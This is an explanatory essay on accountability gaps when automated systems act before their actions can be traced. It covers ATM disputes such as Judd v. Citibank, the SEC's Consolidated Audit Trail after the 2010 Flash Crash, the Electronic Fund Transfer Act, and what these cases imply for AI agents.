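# When systems could act before their actions could be traced: trading, payments, credit and AI agents

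## The problem of systems that act before their actions can be traced

Companies have let automated systems trade shares, pay out cash and decide loan applications since the second half of the twentieth century. In each of these fields, the systems were in use before anyone could reliably establish what they had done, for whom, or why. An accountability gap is the period in which a system can act but nobody can reliably reconstruct, attribute or contest its actions. To reconstruct actions is to work out afterwards what the system did, in what order and with what effect. To attribute an action is to link it to the person or organisation on whose behalf the system took it. The same questions now arise for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as using websites, running software or buying goods, with little human direction at each step.

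Dorothy Judd's 1980 lawsuit against Citibank in New York illustrates most of the problem. She disputed two cash-machine withdrawals, totaling $800, that the bank had charged to her account, one on a February afternoon and one on a March afternoon. She had a letter from her employer stating that she was at work both times, and she testified that she had never lent her card, told anyone her code or written it down. Citibank had computer printouts, which a branch manager translated for the court. The bank argued that only her card and code could have produced those entries, and that not even its own staff could retrieve the code. But its witness admitted that the machines sometimes malfunctioned.

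In *Judd v. Citibank* (1980), Judge John Marmarellis asked "who (or what) to believe, the person or the machine?", when nobody could cross-examine the machine's printout. As plaintiff, Judd had the burden of proof, so she would lose if the evidence was insufficient. Marmarellis accepted that a plaintiff could meet this burden even when a machine's record contradicted a credible witness. Judd got her money back, as Judge Edward Lehner noted in *Porter v. Citibank, N. A.* (1984). Her recovery did not require anyone to find out who had used the machine.

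### Five parts of accountability

People who ask for an "accountable" system may want any of five things: a record of the act, attribution, an explanation of why the system acted as it did, someone who must answer for the loss, and a way for the affected person to contest the outcome. A system can have any one of these without the others, but everyday usage does not distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that writers often confuse responsibility with liability, the legal duty to compensate, and so overlook the duty to account for one's actions.

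Citibank's printout tied each withdrawal to a card and a code. The bank inferred from these who had withdrawn the money, but the inference was not reliable. Similarly, trading records from the same period and later named the broker who handled an order but usually left out the customer who placed it.

A refused loan is the opposite case. The applicant knows which bank turned her down and when, and the bank has her form on file, so the decision is both recorded and attributed. But she may not know whether she was refused because of her income, an old debt or a mistake in someone else's database. Without knowing the reason, she has little to argue with, even if the bank has a complaints desk.

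People can also understand why an accident happened and still have no one to hold responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control. A sandstorm blocks the view, radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Everyone understands what happened, but no one is at fault, and society as a whole bears the loss.

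*Porter* had the opposite outcome. The plaintiff said he had tried to withdraw cash on two days and received none, but the bank's computer charged him $500. Bank staff testified that the machine's cash balanced on the day after the first attempt and that it held $90 too much on the second date. They also believed that a machine sometimes gave one customer's money to the next. Lehner found the plaintiff credible and ordered the bank to repay him, though nobody had established where the $500 went.

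People can still have the right to contest a transaction after the evidence they need is gone. A customer named Job took the British bank Halifax to court over withdrawals that he denied making. By then, according to Finextra's *Court sides with Halifax in chip card clone case*, both his original card and a cryptographic code that could have proved whether the machine had read its chip were gone. The court ruled against him based on printouts from log files.

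Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who advised in many such disputes from 1992, concluded that the party with the burden of proof tends to lose. A customer cannot find the fault inside a bank's system, and a bank has great trouble proving its system sound when a hostile expert challenges it. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* also argues that many security systems exist at least as much to shed liability as to reduce risk. If he is right, an outsider can conclude little from the existence of a record without knowing who designed it and whose case it was meant to support.

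The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a regulator, in which the actor must explain and justify itself and may face sanctions. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws four questions from his definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. A log file alone is not enough to answer any of these questions, but a forum, if one exists, can use it.

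### What makes a record good enough

Records differ in quality, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's securities markets, has set out a useful test. In 2012 it ordered the exchanges to plan what became the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the US database that links orders and trades in shares and options across all exchanges and brokers. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of actions that someone keeps so that others can check them later. The Securities and Exchange Commission (2012) judged the existing trails by four qualities:

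- Accuracy: whether the data about a particular order or trade are correct.
- Completeness: whether the data cover all the activity of interest, in enough detail to answer the question.
- Accessibility: whether the people who need the data can obtain them, combine them and reconcile one source with another.
- Timeliness: how soon the data arrive, and how much processing they need before anyone can use them.

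A record can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. For decades, US regulators identified brokers' customers through a system called Electronic Blue Sheets. It covered only completed trades, leaving out orders that customers had changed or cancelled, and it gave the date of each trade but not the time. Brokers could take days or weeks to reply in full. Investigators could use the system to find out who had bought a share before a takeover, but it was nearly useless for working out which of two orders came first.

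The test also works outside the stock market. Citibank's printout in *Judd* gave times to the minute, but its accuracy was the point in dispute. It did not record who had typed the code, and the court had to rely on a branch manager, who was not a computer expert, to explain it.

The SEC wrote its list for regulators, so it leaves out two things. On accessibility, the SEC asks whether "all appropriate regulators" can acquire the data, but not whether an investor or a bank customer with a grievance can. The four qualities also do not cover reasons, so a trail could be accurate, complete, accessible and prompt without showing the motive for any order.

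### Three historical cases

In stock trading, the computers of brokers and trading firms sent, rerouted and cancelled huge numbers of orders across dozens of venues. Each exchange or industry body kept its own audit trail in its own format, and regulators had no way to follow one order from start to finish or to recognise one customer who traded through several brokers under different names. The investors on the other side of bad trades bore the harm. The weakness became plain after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Securities and Exchange Commission staff could not accurately rebuild the lists of waiting orders from the trails they had.

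In electronic payments, the problem arose between a bank and its own customer. The bank's machine paid out the cash, its computer charged the account, and the bank held whatever evidence existed, but there was no proof that the customer, or someone with her permission, had made the withdrawal. Account holders bore the direct loss, which was usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Banks had reason to worry that accepting every denial would encourage people to withdraw cash and then deny it.

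In consumer credit, lenders acted through scoring formulas, which turned facts about an applicant into a number that determined whether the application was approved. Lenders generally knew what they had decided, but applicants didn't know why and so had no chance to correct an error. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making*, a 2023 essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, uses a loan to explain the danger. A computer can weigh only the kinds of data its designers prepared it to take in, so it misses unusual circumstances that a human adviser might have considered. If the formula is based on past decisions by biased people, it also repeats their bias. People whom lenders had treated unfairly before are the most likely to suffer, and they can't see the pattern from a single refusal letter.

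### Nissenbaum, Matthias and the pacing problem

Philosophers and lawyers have described the general problem in three ways, and the three do not agree about its cause.

In her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, Helen Nissenbaum predicted that computers would bring more and more harms for which nobody accepts responsibility. She started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it and her action was faulty. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the four barriers she saw to assigning blame. When many people work on a system, it is hard to trace who caused what. Treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of programming makes a faulty action look like bad luck. Blaming the computer hides the people who chose to use it, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Finally, software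 companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them in their licence terms.

In her view, these barriers come from the way companies make, sell and install software, not from computing itself, so people could remove them. Machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data, makes one of the excuses more plausible than it was in 1996. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer detector promised to be 94% accurate. Its developer can say that any wrong diagnosis is part of the expected 6%, and there may be no faulty line of code to point to.

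Matthias makes the stronger claim that machines that keep learning in use create a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. He argues that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if they had enough control over what happened. For an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible while it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. This division fails when the machine keeps learning. In one of his examples, an elevator system that adjusts itself to a building's traffic leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the system had changed its own settings since installation, and the operator gave no command. Matthias concludes that society must either face this gap or give up such machines, which he thinks is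 unrealistic.

This gap differs from the accountability gap. Perfect logs of every elevator movement would close much or all of the accountability gap, but they would not solve Matthias's problem. His argument is also weaker about law than about blame. He treats moral responsibility and legal liability together for most of the paper, but a court can make a company pay without finding it blameworthy, as Lehner did in *Porter*. Matthias allows in a footnote that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. That concession restores much of the responsibility his argument removes, since someone nearly always decided to put the machine into service.

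He makes one point that bears directly on records, which is that software agents act outside the "observation horizon" of their creator, who may not learn of a fault until much later. Today's AI agents fit that description. They also fit Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, because one company may train the model, another build the application, and a third sell the goods that the agent orders. In an August 2026 article for AIhub, Medsker and Virmani describe an "accountability vacuum" around agents already in use. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. They add that this person often quietly does the corrective work that prevents most failures, while the AI gets the credit.

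Lawyers tend to attribute the problem to speed. The "pacing problem" is the claim that technology changes faster than the rules meant to govern it. In the introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Andrew Askland gives the example of privacy law, where legislators write rules for a technology as it exists at one moment and practice changes before the rules can work. The foreword warns that if the lag keeps growing, law and ethics will become relics.

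This account is persuasive for detailed technical regulation, but it fits *Judd* rather badly. In October 1977, more than two years before the disputed withdrawals, a national commission set up by Congress in 1974 recommended that banks should have to prove their side of such cases. A rule about who must prove what does not have to describe the machine, so it does not go out of date when the machine changes.

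### Five answers

Lawmakers, courts and companies have tried five main answers. The first is a compulsory record, which requires every participant to report what its systems do in a form that lets a regulator join the reports together. This secures the first two parts of accountability, the record and attribution. The second is to place the loss on the operator, so that a bank, for instance, must prove its claim or pay, even if nobody ever learns what happened. The third is to give reasons to the person affected. Under US credit law, a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send an adverse action notice. The fourth is to limit systems before they act, which aims to leave less to trace. A pre-trade control, for example, automatically checks an order and can block it before it reaches the market. The fifth is to rely on existing law and private rules, such as the contracts that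 bind banks and merchants in a card network. Supporters of this approach would add new legislation only where those prove inadequate.

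## Stock trading and the case for one compulsory record

When a customer gives a share order to a broker, the broker's computers may split it, send the parts to several exchanges and private trading venues, then withdraw some and send them elsewhere. No firm sees the whole route, and an exchange can make rules for its own members but not for its rivals. Supporters of a single compulsory record therefore argue that only a public authority can close the accountability gap, by making every participant report to one place.

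The American experience supports this argument well, because regulators tried several weaker methods first. They asked brokers one at a time for data, then ordered separate audit trails for separate markets, and later tried to combine those trails. Each step filled only some of the gaps.

### Blue sheets and the first order trails

For several decades, regulators who wanted to know who had traded a share sent brokers a questionnaire, known as a "blue sheet" because it was printed on blue paper. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), which asked the public how to reform the country's trading records, gives the history of these forms. In the late 1980s trading grew so fast that the SEC and the exchanges replaced the paper with a common electronic format, the Electronic Blue Sheets, but regulators still had to ask brokers for the information.

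The electronic version left out unfilled orders and times of day, and it also lost detail about the trades it covered. Brokers often fill a large order through many small trades and charge the customer one average price. The blue sheets drew on the back-office records of the firms that settle trades, so they typically showed only the total and the average price. The Securities and Exchange Commission acknowledged in 2012 that investigators might need hundreds of separate requests to rebuild one day's trading in one share.

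In 1996 the National Association of Securities Dealers, the industry body that later became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), settled an enforcement case with the SEC. The settlement required it to build an accurate, time-ordered record of orders and trades in Nasdaq-listed shares. This Order Audit Trail System eventually covered shares listed on every US exchange, but only part of the trading in them. It left out activity on the exchanges themselves, the exchanges' price quotes, brokers who belonged to neither FINRA nor Nasdaq, and orders that market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) placed for their own account.

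The Nasdaq trail also left out options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a set price. In 2000 a second settlement required a group of options exchanges to build their own trail, the Consolidated Options Audit Trail System, but no trail covered shares and options together. Each options exchange also kept its part in a different format and added different items, so it took regulators a long time to follow trading from one exchange to the next.

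The exchange and industry trails usually left out the customer, which made them less useful for catching manipulation. A broker's combined orders can look different from those of any one customer. As a result, surveillance software raised false alarms about harmless mixes of customers' orders and missed schemes hidden by other customers' trades. To find out exactly when a particular customer had traded, staff had to combine an exchange's trail with the blue sheets and then get a third set of data from the broker's own order system. This could take many months, and some investigators gave up trying to establish the times.

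To keep its trail accurate, FINRA ran more than 152 checks on every reported event, or over 40 billion checks a day, and sent back almost 425,000 reports a day for correction. But firms only had to fix contradictions within their own reports. If one broker reported sending an order to another, and the second had no record of receiving it, FINRA marked the records as unmatched and neither firm corrected them. A small number of errors therefore stayed in the trail permanently.

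FINRA also tried to fill the gaps by agreement. It supervised some exchanges under contract and added their trading data to its own. This gave it a wider view, but the links between the records were not fully accurate, and other regulators could not readily access the combined data. The attempt is good evidence against relying on voluntary pooling, since FINRA had more experience with these records than almost anyone and strong reason to make the method work.

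### Rebuilding the Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, broad US share indexes fell about 5% in five minutes and then rebounded. More than 300 shares and exchange-traded funds fell by over 60%. Some that had been trading at $30 or more sold moments later for a penny or less.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published a preliminary report within weeks, but they could not yet identify what had caused the fall or made it worse. Many traders suspected that buyers had suddenly withdrawn. The SEC's economists needed the order book for each share, which lists the waiting offers to buy and sell at each price, to see whether the offers to buy had disappeared before or after prices fell.

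The CFTC had the simpler task of studying the order book of one contract, the E-Mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index. By early July its staff could show second by second how offers to buy had dwindled. SEC staff had to do the same for thousands of stocks that traded in many places at once.

Staff first tried to build the missing order books from FINRA's trail and those of several exchanges. They could link the records well enough to show the trading in one share over a given period, but not well enough to rebuild the books. When a broker passes an order to an exchange, both may record it, and staff who cannot match the two records will count the order twice. Staff also could not reliably put events from different sources in order, so they could not always tell whether an offer had gone before or after a sale.

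In the end, they bought or requested ready-made order-book data from the four exchanges that could supply them and combined these into one picture. The data ran to more than 5.3 billion records, and testing even a small change in how they were combined took significant computer time. The work took nearly five months and recovered an estimated 90% of the day's trades and orders; no complete record existed to check that figure against. The joint report of 30 September 2010 showed that offers to buy had dried up in E-Mini futures before they did in the shares of the S&P 500, although people still dispute what set off the crash.

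Both sides of the current argument about audit trails cite this episode. Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group that favours strict financial regulation, attributes the months of delay largely to regulators' lack of tools and data. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, replies that regulators did reconstruct the crash with the sources they had, and that a consolidated trail is therefore unnecessary.

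Cato is right that the SEC's economists answered their main question without a single compulsory record. They succeeded partly because the question was broad. Data with 10% missing can show that buyers withdrew from one market before another, but it is much less reliable for showing what one firm did in one second, since the missing tenth could include that firm's orders. The delay also held up regulation. The exchanges and the SEC quickly introduced a trial of automatic trading halts for single shares, but the SEC did not think it could design a fuller response until the analysis was finished.

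### How the CAT follows one order

The SEC proposed Rule 613, the rule that led to the CAT, on 26 May 2010. This was only twenty days after the Flash Crash, so the SEC had probably been working on the proposal already, and most of the defects it listed were years old. Better Markets nonetheless calls the crash the impetus for the CAT.

The first version of the rule would have required exchanges and brokers to report every event in real time and in one format, and each order to carry a single identifying number throughout its life. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that such a system would cost about $4 billion to build. After complaints about cost and practicality, the SEC relaxed all three requirements in the final rule of July 2012. Firms had until 8 a.m. the next trading day to report, and they could use different formats if the central database could convert them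 into one. The database had to be able to link every event in an order's life, but the order no longer had to carry a single number throughout.

The final rule kept most of the features that the older trails lacked. Each customer, and anyone else with authority to trade on the account, would have an identifying code that stayed the same at every broker. Firms would use synchronised clocks to record the time of each key event. The same trail would cover shares and options, along with market makers' quotes and brokers' own orders.

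Linking works only if reports from different firms share a piece of information, which database engineers call a key field. In the invented example below, a customer, K, asks her broker to buy 9,000 shares, and the broker splits the order between two exchanges, A and B, and a private venue, C.

| Step | Who reports | Event | Key that links it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broker | K orders 9,000 shares | Customer K, order 71 |
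| 2 | Broker | Sends 4,000 to A, 3,000 to B and 2,000 to C | Order 71, now split into 71-A, 71-B and 71-C |
| 3 | Exchange A | Receives 4,000 and executes all of them | 71-A |
| 4 | Exchange B | Receives 3,000 and executes 1,000 | 71-B |
| 5 | Broker and Exchange B | Cancel the other 2,000 | 71-B |
| 6 | Broker and Venue C | Raise the order at C from 2,000 to 4,000 | 71-C |
| 7 | Venue C | Executes 4,000 | 71-C |

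From any line of the table, a computer can follow the keys back to order 71 and from there to the customer. It can also check that the executed shares (4,000, 1,000 and 4,000) add up to the 9,000 that K wanted.

Without the keys, an investigator looking at the same events would find orders for 9,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 shares, followed by an increase of 2,000. That looks like demand for 20,000 shares, more than twice the real figure. The same duplication across the whole market caused the SEC's first attempt to rebuild the order books of 6 May to fail. The blue sheets would have had the opposite fault, since they might have shown only one purchase of 9,000 shares at an average price.

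Keys can also fail. If Venue C entered the wrong reference, the chain would break between the second step and the seventh. A central database would at least hold both mismatched records. Rule 613 also required the exchanges to state in advance what error rates they expected and how firms would correct mistakes.

Keys link related events, and clocks establish their order. Under the SEC's latest proposal, as described in Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), firms would have to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and clocks used only for events entered by hand within one second. They would have to check the clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the synchronisation logs for at least three years.

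A tolerance of 50 milliseconds allows two clocks to differ by up to 100 milliseconds, because one can be fast while the other is slow. Suppose the broker's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and Venue C's is 50 milliseconds slow. The broker increases its order at C 200 milliseconds after ten o'clock and stamps the change as 250. C executes the larger order 30 milliseconds later, at 230, and stamps the trade as 180. According to the timestamps, C executed the larger order 70 milliseconds before the broker submitted the change. Investigators can be sure which of two events came first only when the timestamps are more than 100 milliseconds apart.

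In this example the keys would solve the problem, because C cannot fill an order it has not received. Unrelated orders have no such link, so if one trader cancelled an offer and another sold within the same tenth of a second, the trail might not show which reacted to the other. Two events entered by hand could appear up to two seconds out of order. Errors of a tenth of a second would hardly have affected the main finding about the Flash Crash, which concerned changes over minutes. They matter much more in a case against one high-speed trader, whose computers can place and cancel many orders in that time.

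Next-morning reporting also means that the CAT cannot stop a bad trade, which automatic checks and trading halts are meant to do. But the reports can still arrive soon enough to help recover money. When the SEC wrote the rule, a fraudster typically had to wait three days for trades to settle before moving the profits abroad, so regulators who spotted the scheme in time could ask a court to freeze the profits.

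### Fourteen years of building

Rule 613 required the exchanges and FINRA to write a joint plan for creating the database, and the SEC approved the plan in November 2016. In April 2020 the SEC allowed brokers to start reporting in five phases. FINRA shut down the old Nasdaq-derived trail in September 2021, once it was satisfied that the new data were reliable enough. On 15 July 2024 the exchanges told the SEC that the CAT was fully in place. SIFMA (2026), the main trade association for US securities firms, puts the process at almost fourteen years, counting from the 2010 proposal.

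The market had grown a great deal by then. In the 2016 plan, the database's expected intake was about 58 billion records a day, or roughly 14.6 trillion a year. According to the SEC, it received 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. One reason was the growth in options quotes, whose daily median rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to about 243.8 billion in March 2025.

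In 2016 the SEC estimated that running the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Critics call this a cost overrun. The budget was more than four times the estimate, but the volume of data was more than ten times what the plan expected. The estimate works out to about $3.80 per million records, while the 2025 budget divided by the 2024 volume is about $1.60 per million events. The comparison is rough because the two counts may not use exactly the same unit, but it suggests that the SEC's main mistake was underestimating how much the market would grow, and that the database itself was not especially inefficient.

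In its comments on the concept release, FINRA (2026), which supports the CAT, attributes much of the system's complexity and expense to design choices in Rule 613 and to the need for SEC approval of the plan and every amendment. The SEC relaxed the rule in 2012 to give the exchanges more freedom, but some of the expensive requirements evidently remained.

The exchanges have since cut spending. The SEC excused them from some requirements in September 2025. That December they proposed further changes that would save $55 million to $73 million a year, according to law firm Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026*. The SEC approved cost-saving changes in 2026. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million, still almost three times the original estimate.

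### Who pays for a record that everyone must keep

The most serious legal trouble over the Consolidated Audit Trail has been about who pays for it. In September 2023 the SEC approved a funding scheme under which brokers would pay most of the cost (CFO Brew, *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2023). Brokers, who had no vote on the spending, objected that the exchanges and FINRA ran the system and set its budget.

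The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, later found the SEC's funding order unlawful. Citadel Securities (2025), one of the largest US trading firms, told the SEC that brokers and their customers had already paid hundreds of millions of dollars under that order, on top of billions to adapt their own systems. It called the funding of the CAT "a historic debacle". Citadel is an interested party, but the CAT's budget does leave out what brokers spend, and every broker must build and maintain its own reporting system. A compulsory record can therefore cost the firms that supply it far more than the organisation that stores it.

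The exchanges submitted a new scheme in September 2025. A revised version took effect through the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment*, dated 16 March 2026. In its *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release*, the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation argues that the industry-funded model leads to overspending and legal uncertainty, and recommends paying for the CAT from the SEC's budget.

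An order to build a shared record leaves much more unresolved than its supporters might hope. Firms that had competed for decades had to agree on a budget and on who would pay it, and the courts could undo the agreement after the money was spent. These difficulties don't weaken the argument that somebody has to compel firms to report.

### Taking the customers' names out

The CAT was supposed to identify customers, which the older trails had failed to do. It would have held personal details of everyone with a US brokerage account, the great majority of whom nobody suspected of anything. With the blue sheets, regulators had asked brokers for names only after they suspected something.

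The SEC has removed these details in stages. In March 2020 it excused the exchanges from collecting individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and years of birth of individual Americans. In January 2026 it made both changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the details already in the database, along with those of foreign customers and companies.

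Opponents of the collection worried mainly about data security and government overreach. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the American Securities Association, which represents smaller financial firms, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" and feared both foreign hackers and government surveillance without a warrant. Randall adds that a lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data strengthened the calls to remove investors' identities. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a research group that favours limited government, did not think better security would be enough. In its comments to the SEC, it questioned whether the CAT exceeds the agency's legal powers and threatens Americans' rights.

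The hacking objection is strong, because nobody can change a date of birth after a thief has copied it. The surveillance objection depends more on what remains in the database. A code can connect one customer's trades at five brokers without revealing her name, which preserves most of the CAT's value for spotting suspicious patterns. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission argued that without a consistent identifier, no amount of technical skill could detect schemes that ran through accounts at several brokers. A code can serve as that identifier without a home address.

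With names removed, the CAT is much better for reconstructing trades than for identifying who made them. Investigators who find a suspicious pattern must again look elsewhere to learn who is behind it, and they still rely on sources such as the Electronic Blue Sheets, a system from the 1980s. SIFMA wants to abolish the blue sheets for shares and listed options and have regulators send questions about flagged accounts through a secure central system instead. This looks like a sensible compromise, since names would stay with the brokers until regulators had a reason to ask for them. How well it worked would depend on how fast the brokers had to answer.

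In a June 2026 letter, Better Markets urged the SEC not to dismantle the CAT "any more than it already has". Schiffrin (2025) had made the group's case the previous autumn in *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT*. Both rely on the Flash Crash, when nearly $1 trillion of share value temporarily disappeared and regulators needed months to work out what had happened. The crash is a good argument for keeping order data in one place, because the SEC's economists tried and failed to rebuild lists of offers, a task that linked data would make easier. It is a weaker answer to the privacy objection, because the economists did not need anyone's address for that work.

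The $1 trillion figure should also be used with care in answering complaints about cost, because a database that receives its reports the next morning would not have prevented any of that loss. The benefits to weigh against $156 million a year are faster explanations after a crash and better detection of manipulation and insider trading, which are harder to price. A direct test would be whether regulators could use the CAT to explain another crash of similar complexity in days instead of months.

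### The SEC's proposal to run the system itself

The SEC's April 2026 concept release reopened nearly every question about the CAT, including its purpose, governance, funding, design and effect on civil liberties. Trade groups asked for a new funding model and for the destruction of personal data already collected, as Chief Investment Officer's *Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release Elicits Strong Industry Support* describes. Comments closed on 22 June. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, then told his staff to draft a rule that would replace Rule 613 but keep the existing infrastructure and reporting specifications, according to Markets Media's *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should Be Made to CAT*.

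The SEC published the resulting proposal, *Restructuring the Governance and Funding Model of the Consolidated Audit Trail*, on 20 November 2026. It would rescind Rule 613 and end the joint plan. Under a new Rule 17a-26, exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information as now, but directly to the SEC or an organisation it chose. The SEC would own and operate the system, and Congress would pay for it through the agency's budget.

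The SEC's main complaint is that it has no vote on the committee that runs the CAT, while each exchange has one. The SEC believes this has made disputes over costs and priorities hard to resolve, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* had already made a similar case, blaming the present arrangement for "insular decision making and significant cost overruns".

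Randall reports that the restructuring is meant to cut operating costs by more than $100 million a year. A cut of that size from the 2026 budget would bring the cost back to about the 2016 estimate, but if the baseline is the initial 2025 budget, the exchanges have already made most of the cut.

FINRA, SIFMA, Citadel and the exchange operators Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX all backed funding from Congress in their responses to the concept release, according to Legis1. They have an obvious interest in moving the cost to taxpayers. Nasdaq and Cboe also asked for all exchanges to have equal access to the data, because they would still have to police their own markets after losing control of the database. Funding from Congress would end the fight between brokers and exchanges, but it would also expose the trail to budget cuts by politicians who dislike it.

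The proposal keeps the compulsory record but changes who is in charge of it. That satisfies most of the critics who complained about money, but not Cato, which wants the SEC to eliminate the CAT. The proposal would also give the government more direct control of the data, yet the American Securities Association, which had warned of government surveillance, welcomed it. The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027 and has set no date for a final rule, so the exchanges still run the CAT under Rule 613.

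## Electronic payments and the case for making the bank prove its claim

The Consolidated Audit Trail took fourteen years partly because regulators and firms had to settle what everyone should record and who would pay for it. Lawmakers can avoid much of that work by leaving record-keeping to the system's operator and making the operator pay whenever it cannot prove its side of a dispute. The United States has done this for electronic payments from consumers' accounts since 1979.

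The case for the rule starts with the bank's control over the evidence. A bank chooses its cash machines, decides what they log and how long to keep the logs, and can install a camera. Its customer can do none of this. If the bank loses whenever the evidence is insufficient, weak records cost it money, so it has a reason to improve them without a regulator telling it how. The customer also gets her money back while the records are still poor, which an audit trail alone cannot do.

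But a bank will pay for better evidence only if the evidence costs less than the claims it would defeat. If false claims cost a bank $15,000 a year, it will pay them rather than spend $50,000 a year on cameras to stop them.

### What a signature proved

Anderson notes that in traditional banking, the bank has to show that it made each debit according to the customer's instructions, known as her mandate. Each cheque gave the bank a paper record of the amount, the payee and a signature it could compare with the one on file. A forger could copy the signature, but an expert could still examine the cheque.

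Electronic payments replaced the signed paper with a message. Customers usually gained access to the system with a plastic card and a personal identification number (PIN), according to *Selected Electronic Funds Transfer Issues* (1982), a background paper by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. A forged signature usually differs at least slightly from the customer's, but a PIN is the same whoever types it, so a correct PIN shows only that the person at the machine knew the number.

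OTA also warned that electronic systems weakened or eliminated some traditional ways of controlling and auditing access to accounts. By then, Congress had been studying the problem for more than seven years.

### The National Commission on Electronic Fund Transfers

Congress created the Commission on 28 October 1974, with 26 members and nine subjects to consider, from competition between banks to the legal rights of customers. The Senate did not confirm a chairman until 1975. The executive director was not appointed until March 1976, after a dispute in which critics suspected him of planning to return to a company in the business. In *The National Commission on Electronic Fund Transfers*, a 1977 law review article, Winkler estimates that the Commission lost over a year while the industry kept building its systems.

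Senator William Proxmire had proposed a moratorium on new systems until the Commission reported, but Congress rejected it and endorsed private experiments, which it meant to be temporary and open to change. Winkler feared that large companies such as AT&T and IBM had already invested so much that changing course might be economically impossible.

The National Commission on Electronic Fund Transfers held its first full hearing, on consumer issues, on 26 October 1976. Much of the testimony, published as *Consumer Issues in EFT, Part I* (1977), was about privacy, but Barry Deutsch, the marketing director of a Philadelphia bank, argued that customers were more worried about mistakes. He said people did not believe that banks could control their error rates or correct errors once they had made them. He cited a 1973 industry survey in which people were reluctant to use automatic deposits and bill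 payments because they feared errors and a loss of control. Nobody in the survey had raised privacy. His own bank prepared payrolls for 600 clients, but only about 5% of the pay went directly into employees' accounts.

Deutsch wanted to sell these services, so his testimony that customers distrusted them is fairly credible. His testimony also suggests that banks stood to gain from a law that protected customers against errors.

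The hearing record includes the transcript of a television report on computer crime. A programmer tried to enter the reporter's bank account by telephone but failed because he lacked that day's access code. He then switched to a model of the bank's system, where he raised the reporter's credit limit from $500 to $10,000 and moved the money into his checking account. The reporter warned that criminals could easily erase or alter magnetic tapes, and that the written records that had helped investigators trace fraud were gone.

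In its final report of October 1977, the Commission recommended that customers should owe nothing for an unauthorised withdrawal unless the bank could prove that the customer's negligence had substantially contributed to the loss and that the bank itself had taken reasonable care. A customer would count as negligent only if she had written her PIN on the card, stored the two together, or willingly let the person who misused them have both. The bank would have to prove its case "without benefit of inference or presumption", a phrase that Marmarellis later quoted in *Judd*. This standard would have ruled out Citibank's main argument against Judd, which was an inference of that kind.

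### The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, step by step

The U.S. *Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (1978) kept the Commission's burden of proof but dropped its negligence test. How much a customer can lose depends mainly on how quickly she reports a problem, which is easier to establish than how careful she was. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation E, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since taken over most of the work of writing them.

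The law first ensures that the customer has her own record. When she uses a machine, the bank must offer her a receipt showing the amount, date and type of transfer, her account, any third party involved, and which machine she used. The bank must also send a statement for each month in which she makes an electronic transfer, and at least every three months otherwise. It must tell her in advance how much she could lose and whom to call.

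If she sees an error, she has 60 days from when the bank sent the statement to report it, in writing or by telephone. She must identify her account, say how much money is involved and explain why she thinks there is a mistake. The bank then has ten business days to investigate and tell her the result. It can take up to 45 days from her report, but only if it provisionally returns the disputed money to her account within those ten business days. She can spend the money while the investigation continues.

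A bank that finds an error must correct it within one business day. If it finds none, it must explain its findings to the customer within three business days and, if asked, provide copies of every document it relied on. Judd had to wait for a trial to hear a branch manager interpret the printouts. Under these provisions, she could have demanded copies before deciding whether to sue.

The limits on the customer's losses are as follows:

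| What the customer does | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it | $50, or the amount taken before the bank knew, if that is less |
| Reports the loss or theft later than that | $500 in total, if the bank shows that prompt notice would have prevented the extra loss |
| Fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it | No fixed limit on later losses that the bank shows a report would have prevented |

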